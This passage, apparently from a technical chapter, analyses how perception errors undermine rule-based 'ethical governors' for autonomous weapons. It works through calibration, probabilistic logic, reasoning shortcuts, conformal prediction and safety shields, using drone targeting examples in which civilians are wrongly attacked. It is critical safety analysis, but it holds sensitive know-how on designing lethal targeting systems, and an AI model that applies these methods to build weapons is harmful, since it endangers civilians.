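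*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction for driverless cars. Position errors caused by rain may be independent from one frame to the next, but errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface are not, because the surface stays the same. In the paper's case study, the tracking software loses a vehicle only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. With a miss rate of 10% per frame, independent misses would cause this once in a billion sequences. If the detector instead misses one car in ten in every frame and always detects the rest, the software loses one car in ten.

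Most real errors fall between these extremes. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaging $n$ frames reduces the random error only as much as this number of independent frames would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For 30 frames with a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9. At 0.9 it is 1.1.

Onal and Chen (2026), in *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video*, tested whether neighbouring frames could help a detector that often confused hoverflies with bees, which look similar. They ran the detector on each image and the five frames before it, and linked the detections of the same insect. The earlier frames rarely contained a correct "hoverfly" label, and combining the detections afterwards did not improve the results. The study does not show that the detector was confidently wrong in every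 frame. A network that learns from several frames before it chooses a label might do better.

The governor's outside intelligence can also repeat the drone's own reports. Suppose a drone reports a man as a combatant with a probability of 0.95, and a headquarters stores the report and later sends it back to the drone as intelligence. Treating it as a second source would raise the odds from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1, or a probability of 0.997, although nobody has learned anything new. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this double counting and warns that combining related measurements as if they were independent makes a system overconfident. For position estimates, it recommends covariance intersection, a method that gives up some precision but works without knowing how the measurements are related.

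When errors vary from frame to frame, repetition makes a mistake more likely, because the prototype's controller needs only one frame above the threshold to propose an attack. If a civilian's score has an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold in each frame, the chance that it passes at least once in 30 frames is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. Requiring 20 of the 30 frames to pass would prevent nearly all of these errors, but would not protect the farmer with the misleading tool.

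A brief gap in detection matters for prohibitions too. If a child steps behind a wall just before the governor rebuilds the blackboard, the child's symbol disappears unless the perception system remembers earlier detections. In simulated driving, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection had a much greater effect on collisions than the share of frames with a detection. Remembering earlier detections shortens the gaps, but the designers must then decide how long to treat a child who has disappeared from view as present.

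### A valid proof of a wrongful attack

Engineers can prove mathematically that a rule checker follows its rules. The five symbols above allow only $2^5 = 32$ possible blackboards, so a computer can test them all. If we leave aside the proportionality step and assume an obligation to attack enemy musters inside the kill zone, the governor permits an attack for exactly one of the 32, the blackboard where *discriminated*, *muster* and *in the kill zone* are present and *landmark* and *hospital* are absent. This proves that the governor never permits an attack when the blackboard shows a landmark or a hospital.

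Now apply the governor's rules to the villagers who are burying a neighbour in an unmapped cemetery:

1. The classifier scores the group 0.97 for "soldiers", which is above the threshold, so "discriminated" is true.
2. The group is large enough, so "muster" is true.
3. The map and the position fix show that "in the kill zone" is true.
4. The blackboard contains no landmark, so "near a landmark" is false by the closed-world assumption.
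5. The blackboard contains no hospital, so "near a hospital" is false in the same way.
6. From lines 4 and 5, both prohibitions on protected sites are false. From line 3, so is the prohibition on attacking outside the kill zone.
7. From lines 1, 2 and 3, the obligation to attack enemy musters is true.
8. From lines 1, 6 and 7, the governor permits the attack.

Lines 6 to 8 follow from the earlier ones, so the derivation is valid. The conclusion is wrong because lines 1, 2 and 4 are false. A valid derivation guarantees a true conclusion only if it starts from true statements. Real soldiers gathering in an empty field would produce the same blackboard, so no amount of testing the checker or writing proofs about it could distinguish the two cases.

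The researchers who develop such proofs acknowledge this limit. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) claim only that the system never chooses an action it believes to be bad, not that nothing bad ever happens. They check this for every possible combination of incoming perceptions. The guarantee is about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects". They defend the narrower claim because proving anything about the outside world requires a model of it, and such models contain assumptions that users may never see.

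*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) later applied similar methods to an ethical governor for robots, which compares the available actions and selects the most ethical.

In the military project, the formal description explicitly includes the assumption about perception. Each vehicle has a property called "canIdentify", meaning that it can recognise when it is about to violate a particular constraint. The software can then prove that no possible course of the mission breaks the constraints. But a person has to enter that property, and the proof does not test whether it is true. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent violation.

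Symbols can also mean something other than what the designers intended. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If training rewards only the correct decision to stop, the system's neural network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights. The error becomes visible when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

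A weapon's developers could cause the same problem by training perception only on whether the final decision to fire or hold was correct. The network could then classify cemeteries as hospitals without any test of those decisions revealing the error. Training and testing the network on separate labels for each symbol reduces this risk.

The proof is still useful because it removes one source of error. If the rules correctly express the law and the checker provably follows them, a missed veto requires at least one wrong symbol. In the example with five symbols, that limits wrongful permissions to 25% of all permissions, and more accurate symbols lower the limit. Without the proof, any faults in the checker would add wrongful permissions. Marra and colleagues regard it as an open question under what conditions guarantees for single components extend to a complete system.

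### Why designers still want symbols

Symbolic rules use the same categories as the laws of war, such as hospital and combatant, so a lawyer can check them. Brutzman and colleagues argue that commanders can bear responsibility for a robot's behaviour only if they can understand its orders and foresee what it will do. They therefore modelled their missions on a ship's command structure, and the software can display a mission as a chart.

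Symbols also make it easier to investigate an accident. Dennis and colleagues note that a system with explicit reasons can report what information it had and what it was trying to achieve. After an attack on the funeral, the governor's record would show "discriminated" and "muster" but no landmark. Investigators would know that the rules had worked as written and that they had to examine the classifier and the map. They could not learn from the record why the classifier had detected soldiers. As Marra and colleagues note, such an explanation accurately reflects the logical steps but does not explain how the network produced its symbols.

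People can also correct symbols. If a screen shows "muster of soldiers", an operator can reply that the people are mourners, and this changes the input to every rule that uses the label. If the screen shows only a score of 0.97 for "fire", the operator can't see which judgment to correct.

A threshold can be an advantage when the scores are poor. If a classifier is badly calibrated, the difference between 0.93 and 0.96 may mean nothing, and a system that calculated with both numbers would give a false impression of precision. A fixed threshold is also a decision that a named person makes before the mission and has to answer for afterwards.

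None of these benefits requires discarding the score. The governor could log 0.81 beside "target discriminated" so that investigators could later see how close the decision was. That would take a few bytes per symbol, but it would not change which attacks the governor permits, because its rules cannot use a number.

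## Rules that reason with probabilities

Classical logic has only two truth values, so the ethical governor must convert every score to true or false before applying the rules. Probabilistic logic instead assigns each basic statement a probability and uses the rules to compute the probability of a conclusion such as "this attack is permitted".

### Adding up the cases

One language of this kind is DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues built by attaching neural networks to an older language, ProbLog. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) includes a burglar alarm example. The program contains three facts with probabilities: there is a burglary (0.1), there is an earthquake (0.2), and Mary hears the alarm if it sounds (0.5). Under its two rules, a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and Mary calls if the alarm sounds and she hears it.

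Each fact can be true or false, which makes eight possible cases. The program treats the facts as independent, so the probability of a case is a product, and the probability of a conclusion $q$ is the sum over all the cases in which $q$ holds:

$$P(q) = \sum_{w \,:\, q \text{ holds in } w} \;\; \prod_{i \text{ true in } w} p_i \prod_{i \text{ false in } w} (1 - p_i)$$

Mary calls in three of the eight cases, when she hears an alarm set off by an earthquake alone (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09), by a burglary alone (0.04), or by both (0.01). The probability that she calls is therefore 0.14. Large programs have too many cases to list, so ProbLog compiles the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that gives the same answer.

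In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply the probabilities, so the softmax score for "soldiers" becomes the probability of the fact "these are soldiers". The language requires that a network's scores add up to 1, but it does not check whether they match how often the network is right.

Suppose a rule permits an attack if the target is a combatant, is not near a protected site and is not surrendering. The perception system gives these statements:

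- combatant: 0.95
- near a protected site: 0.05
- surrendering: 0.05

Only one of the eight cases permits the attack, and its probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A checker with a threshold of 0.95 on each statement would have treated all three as certain. The probabilistic version gives a 14% chance that at least one of them is false.

Objects that the detector misses remain a problem, because ProbLog treats any statement that the program cannot derive as false. A child whom the detector did not find therefore has a probability of zero. But designers can now include the chance of a missed object as a separate fact with its own probability. In the earlier example of a detector at night, 24% of its reports of "no civilians" were wrong. Adding the condition that no unseen civilian is present, with a probability of 0.76, lowers the probability of permission from 0.86 to 0.65.

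### Wrong scores produce wrong permissions

Now suppose the classifier is overconfident, and only 60% of the people it scores at 0.95 are combatants. The correct permission probability is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.54. The program still computes 0.86, which is 32 percentage points too high. Its arithmetic is correct, but the 0.95 score is the only information it receives about the target.

Smaller errors add up when a rule has several conditions. If all three statements have a score of 0.95 but are right only 85% of the time, the program reports 0.86 when the true figure is 0.61. A 10-point gap in each input becomes a 24-point gap in the result.

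Recalibrating scores barely affects a single threshold, but it can change how results rank when a program multiplies scores from different networks. This can happen, for example, when the "combatant" classifier is overconfident and needs a temperature of 2, while the surrender detector is well calibrated.

| Target | Combatant, raw | Not surrendering | Raw result | Combatant, corrected | Corrected result |
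|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.875 | 0.74 |
| Second | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The second target looks safer to attack when the rules use raw scores, but the first looks safer after the correction. An engineer who connects scores to probabilistic rules therefore has to calibrate every network first, under mission conditions, and all the earlier difficulties with unfamiliar conditions still apply.

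### When the rules train the network

The networks described so far were trained before anyone connected them to the rules, but many neuro-symbolic systems train the two together. The labels needed for joint training are easier to obtain. Manhaeve and colleagues taught a network to read handwritten digits by giving it pairs of images and only the sum of each pair. A weapon's developers might similarly have many past decisions to fire or hold, but few images in which somebody has labelled every person and building. Joint training can itself cause overconfidence.

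van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, explain one cause with a traffic light. A rule states that the red and green lights are never on together. The network gives one probability $r$ for red and another, $g$, for green, and the system treats them as independent. Training pushes up the probability that the rule holds, which is

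$$P(\text{rule holds}) = 1 - r \times g$$

This reaches 1 only if $r$ or $g$ is zero. The network therefore becomes certain that a particular light is off, although the rule does not specify which. An even split between "only red" and "only green" would also obey the rule, but the network cannot represent it, because setting both probabilities to 0.5 gives a 25% chance that both lights are on, which training penalises. The team proved that with other rules too, independent probabilities fully satisfy the rule only if some of them are exactly 0 or 1 and those values alone guarantee that it holds.

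A similar rule for a weapon might be that nobody surrenders and fires a gun at the same time. If developers used this rule to train a network on unlabelled footage, the network could satisfy it by becoming certain that a person is not surrendering.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disputed the diagnosis and blamed a training penalty that used only examples that obey the rule. When they repeated the traffic light experiment and added examples that break the rule, the false certainty did not appear. Both lights are on in every pair that breaks the rule, so these pairs teach the network what a lit light looks like. This remedy needs examples that break the rule, though, and there would be little or no footage of people surrendering and shooting at the same time.

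In reply, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the critics chose a problem whose labels allow only one correct reading of the images. They used a task that allows two readings. The network sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and is told only whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every answer right. The network learned the task in all 20 training runs, but in 11 it swapped the digits with high confidence.

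A network that treats the digits as independent could not have expressed the right uncertainty. If it gave each digit a 50% chance of being 1, it would give only a 50% chance that the digits differ, and so fail the task. A network that scored the four digit pairs jointly did learn to split its probability evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0), but it needed a special training penalty because joint networks also tend to be overconfident. The experiments are tiny, but the dispute has narrowed to when independence matters in practice. It does little harm if the training labels settle what each symbol means, but otherwise it hides the ambiguity.

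### Right answers through wrong symbols

The swapped digits are an example of what researchers call a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gives correct final answers but its symbols don't mean what the designers intended. The driving system described earlier, which reports pedestrians as red lights, is another example. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) measured how confident systems are in such symbols.

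One test used sums of handwritten digits, with only some pairs of digits in the training data. DeepProbLog labelled over 90% of the sums correctly, but only about 43% of the digits. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 2% for the sums and 69% for the digits. A tester who checked only the sums would have judged the system accurate and well calibrated. On digit pairs missing from the training data, accuracy on the sums fell almost to zero, and the ECE for the sums rose to 92%.

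The team's remedy, BEARS, trains an ensemble of networks in sequence. Training rewards each network for correct final answers and for reading the symbols differently from earlier ones. One network might report both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another might report both as "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each symbol a probability of 50%, but the decision is still to stop. Green lights keep a high score because the networks agree on them. The table compares BEARS with an ordinary ensemble.

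| ECE of the symbols | DeepProbLog alone | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, familiar pairs | 69% | 64% | 37% |
| Digits, unfamiliar pairs | 87% | 77% | 38% |
| Real dashcam images | 84% | 79% | 58% |

An ordinary ensemble helped much less. Its training also makes the members differ from one another but doesn't take the rules into account, which the team thinks is why BEARS did better. BEARS also cut the ECE of the sums on unfamiliar pairs from 92% to 39%, but raised it on familiar pairs from 2% to 9%. The team found that five to ten networks were enough, and training time grows with the number of networks.

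These are large improvements, but an ECE of 58% on real images is still far too high for any threshold to be of much use. BEARS also leaves the readings ambiguous and only lowers the confidence in them. That can still help developers decide what to label. On a puzzle with coloured shapes, 50 labels were requested for the objects the system was least sure about. More than 90% of the symbols were then correct with BEARS, compared with about 75% without it.

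The benefit for a weapon would appear when the rules change. A network that learned only from decisions to fire or hold might swap the labels for hospitals and cultural landmarks unnoticed, since the governor protects both alike. If new orders lifted the landmark rule for one mission, a network that confidently reports hospitals as landmarks would let the drone attack beside a hospital. If the network instead gave each label a 50% probability, the probability that the rules permit the attack could not exceed 50%.

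Several later studies build on this work. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, produce symbols in a series of steps and assume independence only within each step, so the final symbols can depend on one another. They report strong calibration, including on a rule-based driving task. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between hospitals and landmarks, and examines when a set of rules allows only one meaning for each symbol. Designers could look for such symmetries before training. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) derives a formula for the ideal level of doubt, which spreads probability evenly over the readings that the data cannot distinguish.

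None of this replaces labels for the symbols themselves, which Marconato and colleagues regard as the most reliable protection but also the most expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a survey of shortcuts, includes an impossibility result on bounding their risk. Training each of a weapon's classifiers on its own labels is therefore still safer, though it requires collecting labelled images of surrender, injury and funerals.

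### A robot that looks again

The robot planner in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* shows that a system can respond to uncertainty by gathering more information, not only by refusing to act. A neural network estimates the probability of each relation between household objects on a simulated table, such as "the cup is on the box". Relations with a probability above 0.7 count as true, those below 0.3 as false, and the rest as uncertain. If the plan depends on an uncertain relation, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, and then tries again.

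The robot attempted each task in 50 simulated trials. It succeeded in 94% when stacking objects, 90% when building taller stacks, and 88% when clearing one object and stacking others. It averaged 90.7%, compared with 86.0% when it could not look again, a difference of about seven successes in 150 trials. In a separate test with harder scenes, looking again raised success from 78% to 88%.

The network was much less accurate at identifying symbols than the robot was at completing tasks. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.68, which combines precision with recall (the share of real relations that the network detects). However, the reported precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.65 would give about 0.61. The ECE was 0.073, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was 0.142. A robot can stack cups well with such symbols because it can look again and because many relations on the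 table do not affect the plan.

The best threshold was a moderate one:

| Threshold for "certain" | Tasks completed | Extra looks per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 90.7% | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 78.0% | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the robot used up its attempts looking. The success rate counts a wrong move and a failure to move as equally bad, which would be the wrong measure for a weapon. The paper also gives a formula for the best threshold, but with the fitted value of 4.73 it yields about 0.21, not the reported 0.73, so the measured results are the better guide.

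Each extra look removed about 29% of the remaining uncertainty. At that rate, two looks bring an uncertainty of 0.5 below 0.3, but getting below 0.05 takes seven. A drone may not have time for seven passes, and the calculation assumes that each look adds new information. A closer view would help if an object were blocking the camera, but less with the farmer whose tool looks like a rifle. If the classifier gives him a score of 0.97, the system does not look again.

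All of these results come from a simulator, and the paper warns that the calibration may not carry over to real cameras. After its last attempt, the planner goes ahead with whatever relations count as certain, whereas a weapon would have to hold its fire.

### An ethical governor that reads text

A system from 2026 shares the name of Arkin's design but has neither a perception system nor a set of rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, describe a safety layer for robot arms. Its input is a written description of the task. A language model that the authors trained on everyday moral judgements classifies the description as acceptable or unsafe, and the softmax scores feed a risk score:

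$$R = 0.6\,p_{\text{unsafe}} + 0.2\,(1 - \max(p)) + 0.2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

If $R$ reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position; otherwise it carries out the task. The second term adds risk when the classifier is unsure. The third is supposed to do something similar, but with two classes it does the opposite, since the variance is zero for scores of 0.5 and 0.5 and largest for scores of 1 and 0. The two terms therefore partly cancel. If the classifier confidently labels a dangerous task acceptable, scoring "unsafe" at 0.02, the risk score is only about 0.1, so the arm would carry out the task at almost any reasonable threshold.

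In the main test, the model correctly classified about 73% of 2,782 written statements. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe ones, about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. During training, the loss on new examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 while the loss on the training examples fell below 0.05. Guo and colleagues linked this pattern to overconfidence in image classifiers. The robot arm scenarios were simulated task descriptions, so the study did not test whether the arm would notice a person's hand in its way. The continuous risk score is no safer than the softmax scores it is based on.

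### A threshold at the end

A weapon either fires or does not, so somebody still has to decide how high the permission probability must be before it fires. One alternative is to let the probability influence the choice of action without a cut-off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) does this for software agents that learn by trial and error. An ordinary shield removes the actions it judges unsafe. The paper's shield multiplies the probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

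The team proved that this never makes an agent less safe, but it is not a veto. Suppose a weapon's controller would fire with a probability of 0.9 and hold with 0.1. Firing has a 0.54 chance of being permissible, and holding is always permissible. The shield changes the probability of firing to

$$\frac{0.54 \times 0.9}{0.54 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.83$$

The weapon would still usually fire, even with a 46% chance that the attack is wrongful. That may suit an agent that learns from mistakes in a game, but a weapon needs a probability threshold below which it never fires.

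Yang and colleagues also tested whether keeping the probabilities makes agents safer. In three simple computer games, their agents broke the safety rules 24.5% less often than agents with a shield that rounded the sensor readings to 0 or 1. But the gap was about the same, 25.7%, when both had perfect sensors and rounding lost nothing. The advantage may therefore come mostly from the training method, which also lets agents learn from actions that the other shield would reject.

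Checking further ahead took much more computation. A shield that checked one step into the future needed a circuit of 116 elements and 0.01 seconds, while a four-step check needed 373,676 elements and 27 seconds, which is too slow for a drone closing on a target. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that exact rules for several future steps may be cumbersome to write.

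Applying the threshold to the final result instead of to each symbol still has an advantage, because the decision then depends on the total risk. The table compares two targets under both designs.

| Target | Combatant | Near a protected site | Surrendering | Threshold of 0.95 for each statement | Threshold of 0.90 for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Permits | 0.86, vetoes |
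| Second | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Vetoes | 0.92, permits |

The separate thresholds permit the attack with a 14% risk of error and veto the one with an 8% risk, because one statement about the second target narrowly misses its threshold. A single threshold on the overall risk would never permit the riskier attack while vetoing the safer one.

A single threshold on the permission probability also makes the moral choice explicit. If a wrongful attack is $k$ times as bad as a needless veto, the weapon should fire only when the permission probability exceeds $k/(k+1)$. A commander who considers it 99 times as bad has to set the threshold at 0.99. Separate thresholds spread that judgement across several numbers, and it is hard to tell what overall risk they allow. Testers can also compare the permission probability with the truth in a set of labelled scenes and draw a reliability diagram for the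 decision itself. This would reveal errors from the independence assumption that tests of each classifier would miss.

But a single threshold lets strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another. Suppose a target is almost certainly a combatant and far from any protected site, but there is a 9% chance that they are surrendering. The permission probability is about 0.91, which passes a threshold of 0.90. A soldier who thought there was a 9% chance that someone was surrendering could not justify shooting them by being sure they were a combatant. Designers can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each protection in addition to the final threshold.

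Neither kind of limit helps if the scores are wrong. With a threshold of 0.80 on the result, the overconfident classifier's 0.86 permits the attack, while the correct 0.54 would have stopped it. A different repair therefore passes every plausible label to the rules instead of assuming the score is correct.

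## Rules that check every plausible label

A threshold discards every label but the top one. A rule checker could instead receive a set of plausible labels and allow an attack only if the rules allow it for every label in the set. Deciding which labels are plausible is difficult when the scores may be wrong. Conformal prediction does this by checking how low the scores of correct labels fell on images whose content is known.

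### Building the set

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version of the method. Developers choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and then take three steps:

1. For each of $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on, they subtract the softmax score of the true label from 1. The result, called the nonconformity score, is high if the network gave the true label a low score.
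2. They sort the $n$ results from lowest to highest and pick the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. This is the quantile $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new image, they put every label with a softmax score of at least $1-\hat{q}$ into the set $C$.

The set then contains the true label $Y$ with at least the chosen probability, known as the coverage:

$$P(Y \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The new image's result is then equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions, so it lands at or below the chosen position with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

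Suppose developers have 999 labelled images and choose an error rate of 0.05. They pick result number 950, which is 0.88, so a label needs a score of at least 0.12 to enter a set. If a man scores 0.84 for "combatant", 0.13 for "shepherd" and 0.03 for "no people", his set is {combatant, shepherd}. The rules allow an attack on a combatant but forbid one on a shepherd, so the checker vetoes the attack. A threshold of 0.8 on the top score would have allowed it.

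*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that the guarantee holds regardless of the model's accuracy or the quality of its scores. If an overconfident network often gives the true label a tiny score, $\hat{q}$ rises and more labels enter each set. At a $\hat{q}$ of 0.995, any label scoring 0.005 or more counts as plausible. Overconfidence then leads to needless vetoes, at least while the weapon's images resemble the labelled ones.

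With only two classes, the method is an ordinary threshold whose value comes from data instead of a planner's judgement. The set is {combatant} exactly when "shepherd" scores below 0.12, so "combatant" scores above 0.88. With more classes, the sets also use the scores of the other classes, which a threshold on "combatant" ignores. If two images both score 0.84 for "combatant", but one scores 0.13 for "shepherd" and the other 0.13 for "tank", the checker vetoes the first attack and permits the second, because a tank is also a lawful target.

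A set can also be empty. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.3, a label needs a score of at least 0.7, so an image whose top score is 0.6 gets no labels. Read literally, the rule "allow the attack if every label in the set allows it" then allows the attack, because no label in the set forbids it. Designers have to make an empty set block the attack.

The 95% guarantee applies across all images, not to the permitted attacks alone. Suppose a drone observes 1,000 people and the checker permits attacks on 100 of them. The guarantee allows about 50 of the 1,000 label sets to miss the true label, and all 50 could be among the 100 permitted attacks. Half of those attacks could then be wrongful even though the guarantee holds.

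### A shield for a taxiing aircraft

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combined conformal sets with a shield. Their simulated task was to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot and its camera standing in for the aircraft. A neural network classified each image by distance from the line and by heading, with five distance classes and three heading classes, giving 15 states. The controller could steer left, steer right or go straight.

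The team collected 5,500 simulated images and used 60% of them to train the network and 15%, or 825 images, to build the conformal sets. For each state and action, a program computed the risk of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within the next five steps, assuming the best possible steering after that action. The shield removed actions whose risk exceeded a limit. Given a set of possible states, it kept only the actions it would allow in all of them. If the aircraft would have to steer left in one of those states and right in another, no action remains.

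The team tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage produced larger sets, so the aircraft failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95%, it completed more runs than an aircraft whose shield trusted the network's single best guess. At 99% and 99.5%, it completed fewer, because it was very likely to get stuck. Failures fell partly because a run ends when the aircraft gets stuck, so it cannot fail later.

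The paper's safety theorem applies only to perfect perception. If the aircraft starts in a safe state, never gets stuck and takes only actions with a risk of at most $\lambda$, the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. For a risk limit of 0.1 and 20 steps, that bound is 88%, so even this guarantee is weak over a long run. Scarbro and colleagues leave to future work the guarantees for imperfect perception, both for single actions and for a whole run.

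The obstacle is that the calibration images are not exchangeable with the images a shielded aircraft records. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but the aircraft's steering determines what its camera records next. A drone would have the same problem. If it held fire on ambiguous targets and circled back to them, a larger share of its images would be ambiguous than in the calibration data. The team suggested running the shield, collecting new images, rebuilding the sets and repeating, but did not test this.

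*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) develops a related method that widens the safety margin in proportion to each change in the system's behaviour. The method needs a known limit on how strongly the surroundings can react to that change, and nobody can supply one for an enemy.

### Counting the network's errors

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a method that avoids the dependence on the system's own behaviour. For each true state, the method counts how often the network reports each possible output and turns the counts into ranges that very probably contain the true rates. The network's error rates in a given state do not depend on how often the system visits that state, so the ranges remain valid when the shield changes the system's behaviour. They stop being valid if something else,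 such as fog, moves the rates outside them.

While the system runs, the shield tracks the lowest and highest probability that the ranges allow for each state, and updates them after every action and output. It permits an action only if the lowest probability that the action is safe reaches a threshold.

The paper works through an example with two states, in which an action is safe only in state 1. Before the network's next output, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reports an output that occurs with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The least favourable combination is the lowest prior probability, the lowest rate in state 1 and the highest rate in state 2. Bayes' theorem then gives

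$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$$

The most favourable combination gives 27/31, or about 0.87. The shield therefore permits the action at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6. A program that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and permit the action at both thresholds.

If the state stays the same and the network repeats its output, the lower bound rises to 0.67, above the threshold of 0.6. The calculation treats each output as new evidence, so the probability of "combatant" would also rise for the farmer whose tool looks like a rifle in every frame.

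Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each setting. The table compares their shield with one that uses a single best estimate of each error rate and one that considers only the latest output. Each entry gives the share of runs that failed, then the share that got stuck, at the threshold with the fewest failures.

| Task | Interval shield | Single-estimate shield | Shield without memory |
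|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 25.5%, 21.5% | 35.5%, 15.5% | 8.5%, 91.5% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a grid | 5.5%, 80.5% | 16%, 52.5% | 1%, 99% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Too slow | 1.5%, 0% | 1.5%, 0% |
| Crossing a grid with limited fuel | Too slow | 0%, 84% | 0%, 97.5% |

The interval shield reduced failures in both tasks where it could run, but it also got stuck more often. The best shield depended mainly on how much the sensor revealed about the state. In the pole task, each output nearly identifies the state, so even the simplest shield worked. In the obstacle task, 50 states produce only three outputs, so safe and dangerous positions often look the same. Every shield with few failures there blocked most runs. A weapon whose classifier cannot separate farmers from fighters has a similar problem.

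The interval shield took about 83 milliseconds per decision in the taxiing task, compared with 9 microseconds for the single-estimate shield. A faster version that samples possible probabilities ran on all four tasks, but the guarantee does not cover it.

The paper also compares the interval shield with the conformal shield on the earlier simulated taxiing images. With 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield reduced failures mainly by getting stuck more often, and about six in seven of the runs in which it did not get stuck failed. A designer who cared only about missed vetoes would still choose it.

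At 95% coverage, the conformal shield never got stuck, but 75% of its runs failed. One likely reason is that coverage applies to each image, not to a whole run. If the set for each image misses the true state 5% of the time and the errors are independent, 64% of 20-image runs contain at least one miss.

The interval shield's own guarantee also weakens with every step. If the true error rates lie within the ranges, then

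$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H$$

Here $\beta$ is the shield's threshold and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an action allowed in the true state keeps the system safe for one more step. If both are 0.99, the guarantee is 0.55 after 30 steps and 0.13 after 100, though actual results can be better. In the taxiing task, a threshold of 0.95 guaranteed safety in 36% of runs, but 66% avoided failure. The decay matters little for a munition that makes one decision, but a patrol drone that checks dozens of possible targets would soon have almost no guarantee left.

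### Sets that agree with the rules

A weapon's rules need several symbols at once, such as whether a person is a combatant and whether they are surrendering. Developers can build a conformal set for each symbol and combine the sets, but covering all the symbols together requires dividing the permitted error among them. This makes each set larger, and the number of combinations multiplies.

In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) describe COCOCO, a method that builds one set of symbol combinations and another of final answers. It then uses the rules to shrink both sets, deleting every combination that leads to no answer in the second set and every answer that follows from no combination in the first. The team proved that one round of deletions is enough to make the two sets agree.

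For chest X-rays, COCOCO left an average of 2.9 symptom combinations per set, compared with 5.3 for a method that revises only the answers. The share of sets that contained the true combination fell from 91% to 83%, because each deletion can remove it. If the developers choose error rates $\alpha$ for the answers and $\beta$ for the combinations, the guarantee after the deletions is $1-\alpha-\beta$, provided the rules are correct and complete. Here both rates were 0.1, so the guarantee was 80%.

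On a task where networks tend to learn reasoning shortcuts, reaching right answers through wrong symbols, the older method's sets contained all 100 possible pairs of digits, which correctly indicated that the network's symbols were useless. COCOCO reduced the sets to about 12 pairs, and 90% of the sets still contained the true pair.

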